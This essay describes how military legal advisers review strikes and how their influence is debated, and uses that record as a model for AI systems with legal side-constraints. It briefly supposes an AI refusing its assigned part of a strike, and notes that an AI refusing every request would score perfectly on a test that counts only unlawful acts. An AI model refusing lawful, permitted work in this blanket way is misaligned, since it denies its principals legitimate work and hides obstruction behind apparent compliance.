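# Military Legal Advisers in Targeting Decisions as a Precedent for AI Oversight

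## What military legal advisers do and how a strike is reviewed

Armed forces attach lawyers to their commanders to say whether a planned strike or detention is lawful. These legal advisers belong to the command they advise, sit in its planning meetings and want its operations to succeed, but they must also tell the commander when the law forbids a plan. Some writers on AI want to put AI systems in a similar position. In their layered design, an AI serves an institutional principal (the institution it acts for) but is also bound by a legal side-constraint, a limit that stops it from taking unlawful actions whatever the principal asks. Armed forces have used legal advisers in this way for some fifty years, and the question is how well this has worked and how much of that experience would apply to an AI.

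In the US armed forces, a uniformed lawyer is called a judge advocate, or often a JAG, and the senior one on a commander's staff is the staff judge advocate. Each service also has a top uniformed lawyer, its Judge Advocate General. *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (2025), by the American Bar Association's Standing Committee on Law and National Security, distinguishes the Judge Advocates General, who work in the administrative chain of command that runs each service, from the lawyers who review strikes, who advise commanders in the operational chain that does the fighting. Strike reviewers advise mainly on the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which sets the rules on how states and armed groups may fight.

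### Article 82 and what it leaves open

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, requires states to ensure that legal advisers are available, "when necessary", to advise commanders "at the appropriate level" on how to apply the Conventions and the Protocol, and on what to teach the troops about them. Until the Second World War, states mostly taught their forces the law through manuals, according to *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, a 2021 factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which drafted the Protocol. The rules then grew more complicated, and many states began to employ lawyers before any treaty required them to.

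The 1949 Conventions had no such provision. It came out of talks among government experts between 1971 and 1973, and *Role of legal advisers in armed forces* (1978), an article in the ICRC's own journal, credits the Canadian experts with introducing it and calls it bold. According to the Library of Congress's introduction to Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann's *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977* (1987), the ICRC sent its drafts to governments in June 1973, a diplomatic conference debated them from 1974 to 1977, and the Protocol entered into force in December 1978.

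The final wording is weaker than the draft. The ICRC's *Draft Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions of August 12, 1949* (1973) would have required states to "employ in their armed forces" qualified legal advisers "who shall advise military commanders". The final text drops "employ" and "qualified", and it replaces the adviser's duty to advise with the state's duty to have an adviser available. Neither version easily covers a commander who never asks for advice, but the draft at least assumed that advisers would give it.

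For the comparison with AI, the drafters' reasons matter more than the change of verbs. The commentary to the 1973 draft attributed many violations to ignorance of the rules. *Organization for Battle*, a 1981 study by the US Army lawyer Norsworthy, quotes an ICRC representative who likewise argued at the time that commanders would apply the law better if someone beside them could answer their questions. Such advice helps a commander who does not know the law, but it was never designed to restrain one who knows it and wants to go ahead anyway. A legal side-constraint has to hold against such a principal.

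Article 82 leaves nearly everything else to states. According to the ICRC factsheet, some appoint advisers at almost every level of command, others only at the headquarters of large formations and at military academies, and others only as the need arises. Dinstein (2021), in *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict*, describes a shift in land warfare from placing advisers with divisions towards placing them with brigades and sometimes smaller units. The article does not specify advisers' rank. Dinstein thinks they need a high enough rank to do the job, access to the commander so that they can raise problems unasked, and some distance from the ordinary chain of command. Not all states provide that distance. In some forces the adviser answers only to the officer in charge of the headquarters, while in others the defence ministry's legal department also gives the adviser overall direction.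 Article 82 does not guarantee advisers' independence or give them a veto. National laws fill some of the gaps. In the United States, for example, legal advice has statutory protection.

The ICRC holds that the duty also binds states outside the treaty because it has become customary law, which arises from states' general practice and their acceptance of that practice as law. The ICRC's study of customary law lists the duty as Rule 141 and applies it both in wars between states and in civil wars. Armed groups have no matching obligation, but lacking a lawyer does not excuse anyone's violations. The US government has criticised the study's method in general, saying it relies on military manuals and covers too little of what forces do in operations.

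The US objection to the Protocol has little practical effect on this rule. The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but decided ten years later not to ratify it, with President Reagan calling it "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed". Yet the *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* (Richard, 2019) collects official statements in favour of Article 82. A State Department legal adviser supported the principle, Defense Department lawyers thought state practice could support it as customary law, and the Defense Department's Law of War Manual treats it as consistent with longstanding American practice. Department policy goes further than the treaty by calling for qualified legal advisers "at all levels of command". But the department can rewrite its own policy, and it chooses who fills the posts. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth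 removed senior military lawyers without publicly citing misconduct and replaced the Judge Advocates General of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

### How lawyers reached the targeting room

American practice predates the Protocol and owes much to the My Lai massacre of 16 March 1968, in which US soldiers murdered about 350 Vietnamese civilians. Borch's *"CLAMO" at 25* (2013) recounts that the army charged Lieutenant William Calley and twelve men under Calley's command with murder, and that in 1971 a court-martial convicted only Calley, who received a life sentence and was paroled in 1974. The Defense Department started its Law of War Program the same year. The ICRC's *Availability of Legal Advisers*, a case study of US forces in Iraq in 2003, describes how the program led to the integration of legal advisers into military operations.

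Borch's book *Judge Advocates in Vietnam* describes army lawyers who, between 1959 and 1975, were already looking for ways to be useful beyond their traditional courtroom work. The army later called this kind of practice operational law, meaning all the domestic, foreign and international law that affects US forces in combat or on other missions. The 1983 invasion of Grenada showed how many legal issues an operation could raise, and in December 1988 the Secretary of the Army set up the Center for Law and Military Operations to collect legal lessons from each deployment and pass them to the next set of lawyers. By the 1989 invasion of Panama and the 1991 Gulf War, judge advocates were helping to plan and execute operations.

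This history comes largely from the army's own historian, and it has a slant. In Borch's account, lawyers earned their place by contributing to the success of the mission. They were brought in to help the commander, and they do any checking as members of the staff. The U.S. Air Force doctrine publication *Integration of Legal Support in the Air Operations Center* likewise says commanders should involve judge advocates so that orders neither accidentally permit unlawful acts nor "unnecessarily restrict lawful actions". The lawyer's job therefore includes telling a hesitant commander that a strike is lawful, as well as raising objections.

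### The rules the lawyer applies

Legal advisers review a strike mainly under three rules. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. A house can become a military objective if the enemy fights from it or stores weapons there. The rule of precautions requires the attacker to do what is feasible to check the target and to choose a weapon, time and method that spare civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. A fourth rule, humanity, concerns unnecessary suffering and seldom decides whether an air strike goes ahead.

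The decision in a doubtful case can depend on what the attacker must presume about the target. According to Richard, the 2016 edition of the US Law of War Manual denied that customary law presumes anyone or anything to be civilian. The US Department of Defense has since revised the manual, which now describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The revised text gives a lawyer reviewing an unclear video stronger grounds to ask the analyst for the missing evidence.

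Proportionality is the hardest rule to apply because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, explains how commanders assess military advantage. The advantage must be "concrete and direct", not speculative, but it need not be immediate, and a commander may count what a strike adds to a larger operation. Commanders must decide in good faith, and their decisions are judged on the information available at the time. A strike is disproportionate only if the civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, so harm that slightly outweighs the advantage is not enough.

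In one of the institute's examples, an enemy tank stands beside civilian homes. If it is on a hilltop, pinning down an advancing battalion of about a thousand troops, destroying it may justify the loss of the homes and of people inside them. If the same battalion is dug in around a town and the tank is creeping towards it, the tank is less of a threat, and a strike that would do the same damage may be unlawful. The harm to civilians is the same in both cases, but the target's military value differs, and the commander who wants to attack is best placed to state that value. The lawyer can ask what the strike is for and test the commander's reasoning, but has no independent measure of the target's value.

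### A strike planned over a month

In this invented example, a brigade will advance on a town in four weeks, and intelligence analysts believe that an enemy unit keeps about sixty rockets in a warehouse on the town's outskirts, across the lane from a bakery. The review steps follow Air Force doctrine and Huntley's (2022) account in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*. Huntley, a former Navy judge advocate, advised special operations task forces in the Middle East and Afghanistan at various times between 2006 and 2016.

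A strike with four weeks for planning falls under deliberate targeting, in which the staff plans strikes over days or longer against targets it already knows about. Judge advocates sit on a targeting board with intelligence analysts, planners, weapons specialists, logisticians and weather forecasters. The board starts with the commander's objectives, because every target should contribute to them, and produces a ranked list of targets, a list of restricted targets and a list of places that nobody may strike.

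The analysts propose the warehouse as a target. The lawyer does not know more about warehouses or rockets than they do, and Huntley warns against substituting a lawyer's opinion for an expert's, so the lawyer mostly asks questions. How old are the pictures? Who is the source, and has that source been right before? What connects the building to the rocket unit, rather than to the merchant who owns it? Huntley used to ask staff for "specific and articulable facts", and found that making an analyst explain the conclusion aloud either confirmed it or exposed a gap. Here the newest picture is eleven days old. There is time to order new ones, which show covered trucks unloading at night.

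The staff must then choose the weapon and estimate civilian harm together, because the damage depends on the bomb. The targeting specialists first propose dropping a large bomb at midday. The estimators combine computer modelling with intelligence on who is usually nearby to predict up to nine deaths in and around the bakery. The lawyer asks whether another weapon or another hour would still destroy the rockets. Two weeks of observation have shown that the bakers arrive at three in the morning and that the lane is empty from about ten at night. Using a smaller bomb at eleven at night lowers the estimate to one death, that of a watchman in the yard next door.

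That figure is less reliable than it looks. Huntley explains that the formal estimate is not designed to account for passing civilians or secondary explosions, and this building is supposed to be full of rockets. The law requires the attacker to consider the harm it should expect, and a staff that believes the rockets are there should expect them to explode. A lawyer who understands the estimate will therefore want someone to judge how far the fragments could fly before anyone relies on the figure of one, a step that a lawyer who knows only the law will miss.

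The strike must then comply with the rules of engagement, the force's own orders on when, where, how and against whom it may use force. These rules must stay within the law and are often stricter. In the US military, they form a classified appendix to the operations order. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, judge advocates draft them with operations planners and often weapons experts, and the commander approves the result. The lawyer reviewing the warehouse strike may therefore be applying rules that other lawyers helped to write. Suppose the rules let the brigade commander approve a strike only when the estimate is zero. If the estimate is one death, the decision goes to a general, whose staff has its own lawyers.

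The lawyer now advises that the warehouse is a military objective and that the expected harm is not excessive given what sixty rockets could do to the advance. This opinion applies to a strike with the smaller bomb at the later hour. A lawyer who objected would also be expected to offer alternatives. The general reads the opinion with the rest of the file and decides whether to strike.

Judge advocates have several chances to catch a mistake before and during a strike. In a US air operations centre, they review the objectives while the strategy is being planned, help draw up the target list and the daily orders to aircrews, and remain available during the attack.

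### The same rockets in half an hour

Suppose instead that the staff never found the warehouse. At 6.40 on the morning of the advance, a drone crew sees a truck carrying long tubes under a tarpaulin stop outside the bakery, where about fifteen people are queuing. An operations officer thinks the truck will leave within half an hour, perhaps for a firing position. Handling targets that appear during operations is called dynamic targeting. A strike cell decides whether to attack. This team is on duty around the clock and has most of the same specialists as the targeting board, including a judge advocate.

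The legal questions have not changed, but the judge advocate has less time and evidence to answer them. Doctrine tells the judge advocate to consider whether the target data are sufficient and accurate, whether the strike fits the law and the rules of engagement, and whether friendly troops might be in the way. The tubes could be rockets or irrigation pipe. With a month to decide, the judge advocate could have waited for new pictures, but five minutes have already passed and the only evidence is a video feed, an analyst's reading of it, and whatever the cell already knew about the rocket unit.

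The only armed aircraft within reach carries one type of bomb, so there is little choice of weapon. The estimators work quickly from the information on file, which may not cover how people in the neighbourhood usually behave. Huntley notes that if nobody collected information on civilian movements beforehand, the estimate cannot account for them, and civilian casualties become more likely. The estimators predict ten or more deaths. At 6.54 the lawyer tells the commander that the strike is beyond the commander's authority and needs the general's approval. Checking approvals is a modest part of the job, but air force doctrine gives judge advocates a significant role in it, and on a busy morning it may be the only step that brings in a second opinion.

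While the call goes through, the lawyer asks whether the aircraft could follow the truck and strike on the open road. If feasible, this would be a legal precaution. The commander has to weigh it against the risk that the truck will disappear into a garage or fire at the brigade, and decides to follow. At 7.10 the truck is among empty fields, the estimate is zero, and the commander can approve the strike alone.

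Even then, the review can start again. The Lieber Institute article describes a hypothetical task force that has studied an enemy leader's daily movements and plans to kill the leader on a rural road, using a specialised missile chosen to limit the damage. Just before the attack, the leader stops to pick up a hitchhiker. The earlier legal approval does not cover this unforeseen passenger, so the commander must redo the proportionality judgment on the spot, and may have only seconds to do it even though the strike began as deliberate targeting.

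In this version the lawyer has had half an hour, one main source of information and no colleague to reread the file. Preparation partly makes up for this. A judge advocate who has attended the planning meetings and sat through the night shift already knows what the rocket unit's trucks look like and why the commander cares about them. Huntley says that a lawyer who waits in the office for questions "has failed".

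The vast majority of US targeting in the two decades before Huntley wrote used the faster, dynamic process, largely because the enemy had few fixed bases and fought from among civilians. Reports by outside groups and the US government found that mistakes that kill civilians are more likely in dynamic and self-defence strikes than in deliberate ones. Fast strikes also tend to hit less certain targets, in more crowded places, with less intelligence, so these mistakes cannot simply be attributed to hurried legal advice. A lawyer with unlimited time could not have supplied the missing facts.

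Lawyers have the least to do in self-defence strikes, a form of dynamic targeting against someone who is attacking US forces or has shown hostile intent towards them. These strikes often need no formal estimate of civilian harm, and the highest-ranking person on the ground may be able to call in one that would otherwise need a general's approval. Distinction, precautions and proportionality still apply, but the lawyer is in a distant operations centre while troops report that they are in danger. The amount of review therefore depends partly on how the people requesting a strike describe it. The New York Times reported accusations that special operations personnel exploited this by calling strikes self-defence when they were not. It also reported that, on a broad reading of hostile intent, even a car driving miles from friendly forces could sometimes become a target. Huntley's test was stricter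 and required further intelligence, such as an intercepted call about an attack, before anyone could strike such a car.

### Who decides

In both versions of the invented strike, the decision belonged to a commander. Huntley says that judge advocates do not approve targets and have no veto, and that their presence does not guarantee a lawful strike. Air force doctrine and the ICRC factsheet also leave the decision with the commander. A legal opinion that the midday strike on the warehouse would be unlawful would have been one input to the general's decision, along with the weather forecast, and the general could still have ordered the strike.

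In Israel, military lawyers can in practice veto their commanders, an arrangement Dinstein calls unique. Yet the Winograd Commission, an official Israeli inquiry into the 2006 war with Hezbollah, concluded that commanders in combat should spend their time fighting, not consulting lawyers. Dinstein replies that the lawyers sit at the headquarters of large formations, where staff discussions go on all day anyway, and that commanders themselves often ask for the advice because they would rather pause briefly than face prosecution later.

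An AI with a legal side-constraint would fit neither arrangement exactly. A judge advocate does not carry out the strike, so others can proceed despite an objection. An AI assigned part of the work, such as matching weapons to targets, could refuse to do that part. Whether its refusal stopped the strike would depend on how easily the command could do that part without the AI.

A commander may ignore the human adviser's objection, but the objection still has legal consequences. Dinstein writes that a court will treat a commander's refusal to follow legal advice as an aggravating circumstance when it sets the punishment for a war crime. If the lawyer instead wrongly clears a civilian building as a target, Dinstein argues, a commander who relied on the advice in good faith cannot be convicted of a war crime unless the advice was manifestly wrong. In his view, the lawyer who dismissed doubts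 about the target could be charged as an accomplice.

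## Theories of how legal advisers affect commanders

Commanders have a reason to listen to their lawyers because following or ignoring legal advice has legal consequences, but writers disagree about how the advice changes commanders' behaviour. Some expect lawyers to restrain commanders from unlawful acts, while critics of the law of armed conflict think legal approval mostly makes commanders more willing to use force. Others, including the current US defence secretary, complain that lawyers hinder lawful operations.

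### Restraint through compliance staff

The hopeful account of legal advisers' influence comes from the study of organisations. Inside any large organisation, a rule imposed from outside competes with targets, deadlines and loyalty to colleagues, and often nobody's career depends on the rule. Appointing a compliance officer gives one person a professional reason to care about it. On this theory, the appointment makes a difference only if the officer works close enough to the business to see what is going on and has the rank and access to interrupt a senior manager. Someone other than that manager should also control the officer's promotion, because otherwise the officer soon learns not to disagree with the manager.

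The legal scholar Laura Dickinson has used interviews to apply this theory to judge advocates. Dinstein's demands for rank, access and some distance from the chain of command follow the same reasoning. A lawyer who attends planning meetings hears about a doubtful strike while it is still easy to change. Much of the lawyer's effect may come before anyone objects, because planners who expect a question about their source will check it first, and may drop a plan they know the lawyer will oppose. The theory is therefore hard to refute, since a lawyer who never objects could be either very effective or useless.

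Supporters of the theory recognise that its conditions may not be met. Hillman (2011) calls judge advocates a "critical bulwark" against abuses of authority by US forces, but warns that advising on operations strains their professional identity. Cohen (2025), an army officer studying law, describes how judge advocates' hopes of promotion conflict with the ethically hazardous situations they face. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (2026) therefore calls on Congress to protect military lawyers from improper political pressure.

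### Legal approval as a licence

David Kennedy, a Harvard law professor, is much less hopeful in *Of War and Law* (2006). Kennedy argues that soldiers and humanitarians now share a legal vocabulary. An aid group and a commander can disagree about whether the same strike is "proportionate" because the word leaves room for both views. Armed forces have learned to use this vocabulary to reassure allies, answer critics and settle doubts in their own ranks. A commander who hears that a strike is lawful may also stop feeling responsible for choosing to kill people. Chris Jochnick and Roger Normand had made a historical version of the argument in *The Legitimation of Violence* (1994). In their view, states deliberately wrote laws of war that would rarely obstruct military needs, then used compliance with them to make violence look humane.

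Frontline's *Lt. Gen. Michael DeLong*, a 2006 interview with the former deputy head of US Central Command, gives a good example of the attitude Kennedy describes. In November 2002, after a call from the CIA director, DeLong ordered a US drone strike in Yemen that killed Abu Ali al-Harithi, a senior al-Qaeda member. He later defended the strike by saying, "We had our lawyer there. Everything was done right." He also said the strike followed rules of engagement set in advance, but did not say what the lawyer asked or advised. The remark shows a commander using a lawyer's presence to justify a strike years afterwards. It is weaker evidence for Kennedy's larger claim, which requires that the lawyer made the commander readier to fire at the time.

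Legal advice could have this effect even if it were always correct. Suppose a lawyer stops four unlawful strikes that would each have killed three civilians. The same lawyer correctly tells a commander that ten other strikes are lawful, and the commander, who would otherwise have called them off, goes ahead. Each kills two civilians, so the lawyer has prevented twelve deaths and enabled twenty. A defender of the system would answer that the ten strikes had military value, perhaps saving lives elsewhere, and that the lawyer's duty was to state the law accurately. Still, a record of perfect legal compliance would be weak evidence against Kennedy's critique.

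### The argument that lawyers undermine civilian control

Sulmasy and Yoo (2007), in *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military*, argue that uniformed lawyers pursue their own preferences against those of the elected leaders they serve. Sulmasy was a judge advocate who taught at the US Coast Guard Academy. Yoo, a law professor, had earlier worked in the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal opinions the executive branch treats as binding. He had written some of the opinions that judge advocates opposed.

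Their model treats civilian leaders as the principal and the armed forces as the agent. Civilians delegate decisions to officers because officers know more about war, but this expertise also makes it hard for civilians to tell whether officers are carrying out the policy or substituting their own. Economists call such behaviour shirking. In a company it usually means doing less work. In the armed forces, Sulmasy and Yoo use it for officers who leak information, delay orders or exaggerate what an operation would need. The agent obeys when

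F > S − (d × p × c)

Here F is the agent's payoff from following civilian policy and S is its payoff from following its own preferences. The last term is the expected penalty for getting caught, which is the chance of discovery (d) times the chance of punishment after discovery (p) times the severity of that punishment (c). In an invented example, F is 6, S is 10, c is 10, d is 0.5 and p is 0.4. The expected penalty is 2, so the agent resists because 10 minus 2 is more than 6. If punishment after discovery becomes certain, the expected penalty rises to 5 and the agent obeys, because resisting would now yield only 5.

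Sulmasy and Yoo apply the model to disputes over detention after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Relying partly on press reports, they write that senior judge advocates opposed President Bush's February 2002 decision that the Geneva Conventions did not apply to the conflict with al-Qaeda. Several apparently went in secret to private lawyers and urged them to sue on behalf of detainees. Judge advocates representing detainees also lobbied members of Congress against the military commissions, special courts Bush had set up to try terrorism suspects. In 2006 the top lawyers of the Army and the Marines told Congress that withholding classified evidence from defendants would violate the Conventions.

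Sulmasy and Yoo argue that these lawyers were dividing the principal, the authority to which a military agent answers. In their view, once Congress or the courts have a say, no single superior can set the policy or easily punish the agent. They see appeals to customary international law as a similar attempt to add foreign opinion to the authorities the president must satisfy. Their suggested remedies include giving civilian Defense Department lawyers clearer authority over judge advocates, cutting the legal corps' budget and staff, and removing, demoting or transferring those who resist.

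Sulmasy and Yoo's model leaves out whether the lawyers were right. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the military commissions violated the Geneva Conventions. Sulmasy and Yoo report this ruling, but their model treats both a lawyer who correctly says a policy is illegal and one who merely dislikes it as agents whose preferences differ from the principal's. If an AI with a legal side-constraint refused an instruction, its principal would likewise have to work out whether the law required the refusal.

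They also have much less evidence about combat than about detention. They cite a book and a speech to support their claim that deference to judge advocates has limited some combat operations, but describe no strike that a lawyer wrongly stopped. They call it "no coincidence" that the lawyers' role grew while civil-military relations worsened, but do not test whether one caused the other. Much of their account of that decline comes from the historian Richard Kohn. When Yoo (2009) wrote about civilian control again, Kohn (2009) replied that errors of fact and interpretation invalidated the new article's analysis.

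Kramer and Schmitt (2008), in *Lawyers on horseback?*, reply that judge advocates strengthen civilian control. Because these lawyers help develop policy as well as apply it, they are well placed to make sure that forces on the battlefield understand and follow what civilian leaders want. In principal-agent terms, they help the principal monitor the agent. A defence secretary cannot watch every strike, but a lawyer in the operations centre can check each one against rules that reflect the secretary's policy.

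Kramer and Schmitt also reject the charge that lawyers obstruct operations, and say that people who make it reveal their lack of operational experience. They also had a stake in the argument, since Kramer was a serving judge advocate and both taught at the Naval War College. Alan Kaufman, a senior Navy lawyer, sided with them in a comment on the blog of the law professor Anderson (2007), disagreeing with Sulmasy and Yoo about both the rift and the role of judge advocates. To some extent the two camps are describing different work, since the same lawyer could faithfully apply civilian policy to air strikes and also lobby Congress against civilian policy on detention.

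Dowd (2015) also supports the complaint about combat in *Lawyers and Warriors*, an essay for the American Legion, a veterans' organisation. Dowd quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who wrote that NATO's lawyers became "in effect, its tactical commanders" in the 1999 Kosovo campaign, and the law professor Nathan Sales, who found that judge advocates sometimes advise against lawful strikes that they consider unwise. Such advice is the basis for the most serious form of the complaint, because a commander may mistake a lawyer's policy opinion for a statement of law. Dowd also complains about strict rules of engagement in Afghanistan, but a commander approves those rules, so a lawyer who enforces them may be frustrating the troops while doing what the command wants.

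Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the complaint official when he called military lawyers "roadblocks". The dismissals of top lawyers in 2025 and Hegseth's March 2026 review of legal offices, which the blogger Ham describes, resemble the remedies that Sulmasy and Yoo proposed. In their model, punishing resistance more heavily produces more obedience. But such punishment also discourages lawyers from reporting that an order is unlawful, so those who believe in restraint want to protect lawyers from this pressure.

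### The strike on Mullah Omar

Critics of military lawyers often cite the first night of the US war in Afghanistan, 7 October 2001. A Predator drone operated from CIA headquarters tracked a convoy to a building in Kandahar. US officials believed the convoy was carrying Mullah Mohammed Omar, the Taliban's leader. US forces did not bomb the building while they thought Omar was inside. The drone fired at a vehicle outside instead, and Omar escaped. In Dowd's version, a judge advocate at Central Command, the Florida headquarters running the war, "blocked" an attack on the convoy and arguably prolonged the war.

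The story became public a week later in a *New Yorker* article by Seymour Hersh, and the first writers to retell it disagreed about the lawyer's role. The columnist Cockburn (2001), who doubted that a drone could have identified Omar, wrote that a finicky military lawyer "nixed" the strike. Buncombe (2001), in *CIA 'had the opportunity, but not the authority'*, attributed the objection to General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, who reportedly cited a legal obstacle.

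Hersh gave another version in an interview for CNN's *America Strikes Back* (2001). In this one, Franks was the first to urge caution, telling the lawyer that they should make sure they had the right man and avoid harming others. Firing at the vehicles was apparently meant to bring Omar outside, where the drone could get a better look. When the presenter asked whether it had all come down to a legal decision, Hersh did not answer directly. According to Dawn's *US missed chance to kill Omar* (2001), Hersh had said that the precise sequence of events was unclear. VOA reported that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld declined to respond directly to the article.

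Two later reconstructions do not mention a lawyer's objection. Whittle (2014), in *How We Missed Mullah Omar*, writes that planners had decided earlier that night not to bomb Omar's home because they feared killing innocent people. When the convoy stopped in Kandahar, Franks kept the decision on bombing the second building for himself. Before the war, President Bush and Rumsfeld had told Franks that they considered civilian deaths and damage to mosques a strategic matter, because such harm could turn potential friends into enemies.

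Woods (2015), in *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike*, stresses confusion over who was in charge. Lieutenant General Chuck Wald and his deputy, David Deptula, were running the air campaign from Saudi Arabia. Deptula told Woods that they had wanted to bomb the building with aircraft that were two minutes away, but Central Command and the CIA chose the drone instead. Wald said that nobody kept them informed and that he first learned of the drone's role when an unknown voice on the radio cleared it to fire. Deptula was on one side of a bitter dispute over control of the drone, so his account is slanted. But he was angry about the missed chance and had every reason to blame a lawyer, and in Woods's account he instead criticises the choice to fire at an empty truck.

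A lawyer may still have advised Franks against the strike, but the decision was Franks's to make. If Whittle is right that he held back to avoid civilian deaths, Franks was following the policy of the president and the defence secretary. The case would then fit badly with the theory it usually illustrates and would instead be an example of the civilian control that Kramer and Schmitt describe, even though Rumsfeld was reportedly furious about the result.

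### Five steps to stopping an unlawful act

The dispute over Omar shows that asking only whether a lawyer "blocked" a strike reveals little. For legal advice to stop an unlawful act that a commander would otherwise carry out, the commander or staff must first ask the adviser, or have the adviser in the room when the plan comes up, and supply the relevant facts. The adviser must then correctly judge the act unlawful and say so, and the commander must heed the advice.

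The chance that all five happen is the product of their conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. As an illustration, if each probability is 0.9, the result is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

So an arrangement that works nine times in ten at every step would still let through about four in ten of these unlawful acts. To stop nine in ten overall, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time. The overall success rate also cannot exceed that of the weakest step. If commanders ask about only half of their unlawful plans, even a perfect lawyer whom they always obey will stop at most half.

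These probabilities apply to unlawful plans, which may differ from ordinary ones. Commanders have the most to gain by not consulting a lawyer when they suspect the answer will be no. If a command consults its lawyer on 95 strikes out of 100, but the five it withholds are the only unlawful ones, the probability at the first step is zero.

The calculation can also understate a lawyer's influence. It leaves out plans that staff abandon because they expect an objection. A lawyer with poor information may also stop an unlawful strike by objecting to it for the wrong reason.

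The three theories lead to different expectations at each step. Their authors did not write in these terms, so the table extends their arguments.

| Step | If advisers restrain | If advisers legitimise | If advisers obstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander asks | Usually, if the lawyer attends planning meetings | Often, because approval is useful; less often if a refusal seems likely | Too often, even when the law is clear |
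| Staff supply the facts | Usually, if the lawyer has rank and access | Selectively, favouring facts that support approval | Usually, but the lawyer demands more certainty than the law requires |
| The adviser judges correctly | Usually, thanks to training and professional commitment | Flexible rules allow an answer that suits the commander | The lawyer catches unlawful plans but also condemns lawful ones on policy grounds |
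| The adviser says so | Usually, if the commander does not control the lawyer's career | Seldom as a flat no; more often as advice on making the plan acceptable | Readily, and sometimes to Congress or the courts as well |
| The commander heeds the advice | Usually | Readily when the answer is yes, less so when it is no | Too readily on the battlefield, out of fear of the consequences |

Counting refusals will not show which theory is right. A lawyer who approves every strike may be rubber-stamping, which means approving what the commander wants with no real chance of a refusal, or the staff may have learned to bring only lawful plans. Better evidence comes from cases in which a commander wanted to do something unlawful and the record shows what the lawyer knew, what the lawyer said and what happened next.

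The five-step test also cannot measure obstruction by itself, because it counts only unlawful acts. A lawyer who objected to every plan would never miss an unlawful one, and so would get a perfect score at the third and fourth steps, as would an AI that refused every request. A fair assessment therefore also has to count the lawful acts that an adviser stops. If a lawyer did dissuade Franks from a lawful strike on Omar, that strike would be one of them.

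## Laws and rules on the independence of legal advisers

Legal advice can stop an unlawful strike only if a lawyer who objects is willing to tell the commander. Lawmakers can encourage lawyers to speak up by forbidding interference with their advice, or by giving them a second superior outside the command. Statutes, orders and organisation charts are better evidence of how a government designed the lawyer's job than of how the job works during an operation.

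### One superior or two

The ICRC describes two arrangements, one in which the adviser answers only to the commander and another in which the adviser also answers to the defence ministry's legal department. If a lawyer annoys a brigade commander by saying that a strike would be unlawful, and that commander is the lawyer's only superior, the commander still writes the lawyer's evaluation and influences the next posting, and the lawyer has nobody else to turn to. A lawyer who also answers to a legal department can ask the department for support or correction, and will still work for it after the commander has moved on. The ICRC lists among the adviser's wartime tasks checking that subordinate units follow the procedure for consulting lawyers, which is easier if the lawyers in those units can report a commander who has stopped consulting them.

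A second superior in the legal department protects an adviser less when the pressure comes from the ministry. If the minister wants an operation, the legal department may press the adviser to approve it. The United States has an elaborate version of this arrangement, and most recent disputes there concern pressure from the top of the Department of Defense rather than from commanders in the field.

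### The American ban on interference

Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, bars Defense Department officers and employees from interfering with the independent legal advice that the Army's Judge Advocate General gives to the Army's civilian secretary or chief of staff. The same ban protects the advice that judge advocates serving with units give their commanders. The other services have parallel provisions, and Title 10 gives the same protection to the legal counsel of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer.

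The section bans interference but does not define it or set a penalty for it. It protects a lawyer who gives advice but does not require a commander to ask for any, so a commander who leaves the lawyer out of a meeting may not have violated it. It also binds only people in the Defense Department, so it does not cover the president or the attorney general.

Congress added the ban in October 2004, after senior judge advocates had clashed with administration lawyers over the interrogation of detainees. The same act removed a clause that let the president end the Judge Advocate General's appointment at any time, and it changed the term of office from "normally" four years to four years.

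The change probably does not give the Judge Advocate General job security. The next section of the code, on the Chief of the Army Reserve, also sets a four-year term and allows removal "for cause", but the section on the Judge Advocate General has no removal rule. In *Parsons v. United States* (1897), the Supreme Court held that a four-year term did not stop the president from dismissing a federal prosecutor early, and a court might well read this term the same way. Protect Democracy wants Congress to state explicitly that the president needs good cause to remove a Judge Advocate General.

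Congress also used rank to strengthen the lawyers' position. In 2006 it required the Army's Judge Advocate General to hold at least two stars, and in January 2008 it raised the minimum to three. A defence official quoted by Protect Democracy explained that two-star officers sat against the wall rather than at the table in high-level meetings, and could not get into some meetings. Senator Lindsey Graham, a former Air Force lawyer, had argued in 2004 that three stars would give military lawyers more weight in such meetings.

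The three-star requirement lasted less than nine years. Congress dropped it in December 2016, in the defence act for 2017, as part of a wider effort to reduce the number of generals and admirals. The same act removed the guarantee of one-star rank for the chairman's legal counsel. The services kept appointing three-star Judge Advocates General until 2025, but only by custom. The administration then chose two-star officers, which required no change in the law.

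### Who supervises the lawyer, and who is the client

Judge advocates have a technical chain of legal supervision alongside the chain of command. A brigade's lawyer takes professional guidance from the division's staff judge advocate, who takes it from a more senior one, and so on up to the Judge Advocate General. Title 10 requires the Army's Judge Advocate General to direct the members of the legal corps in their duties. Article 6 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code for US forces, entitles a staff judge advocate to communicate directly with the lawyer of a higher command or with the Judge Advocate General. Congress wrote Article 6 mainly for courts-martial, but a lawyer worried about an operation can use the same channels.

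The chain does not cover every decision. According to *DoW General Counsel*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), the civilian office of that name advises the defence secretary and the rest of the department. It does not advise the military services or the combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. A combatant commander therefore gets legal advice from a staff judge advocate. The secretary's adviser is the general counsel, a political appointee whom the ban on interference does not protect. If the secretary makes a decision personally, the chairman's legal counsel may be the only uniformed lawyer close to it.

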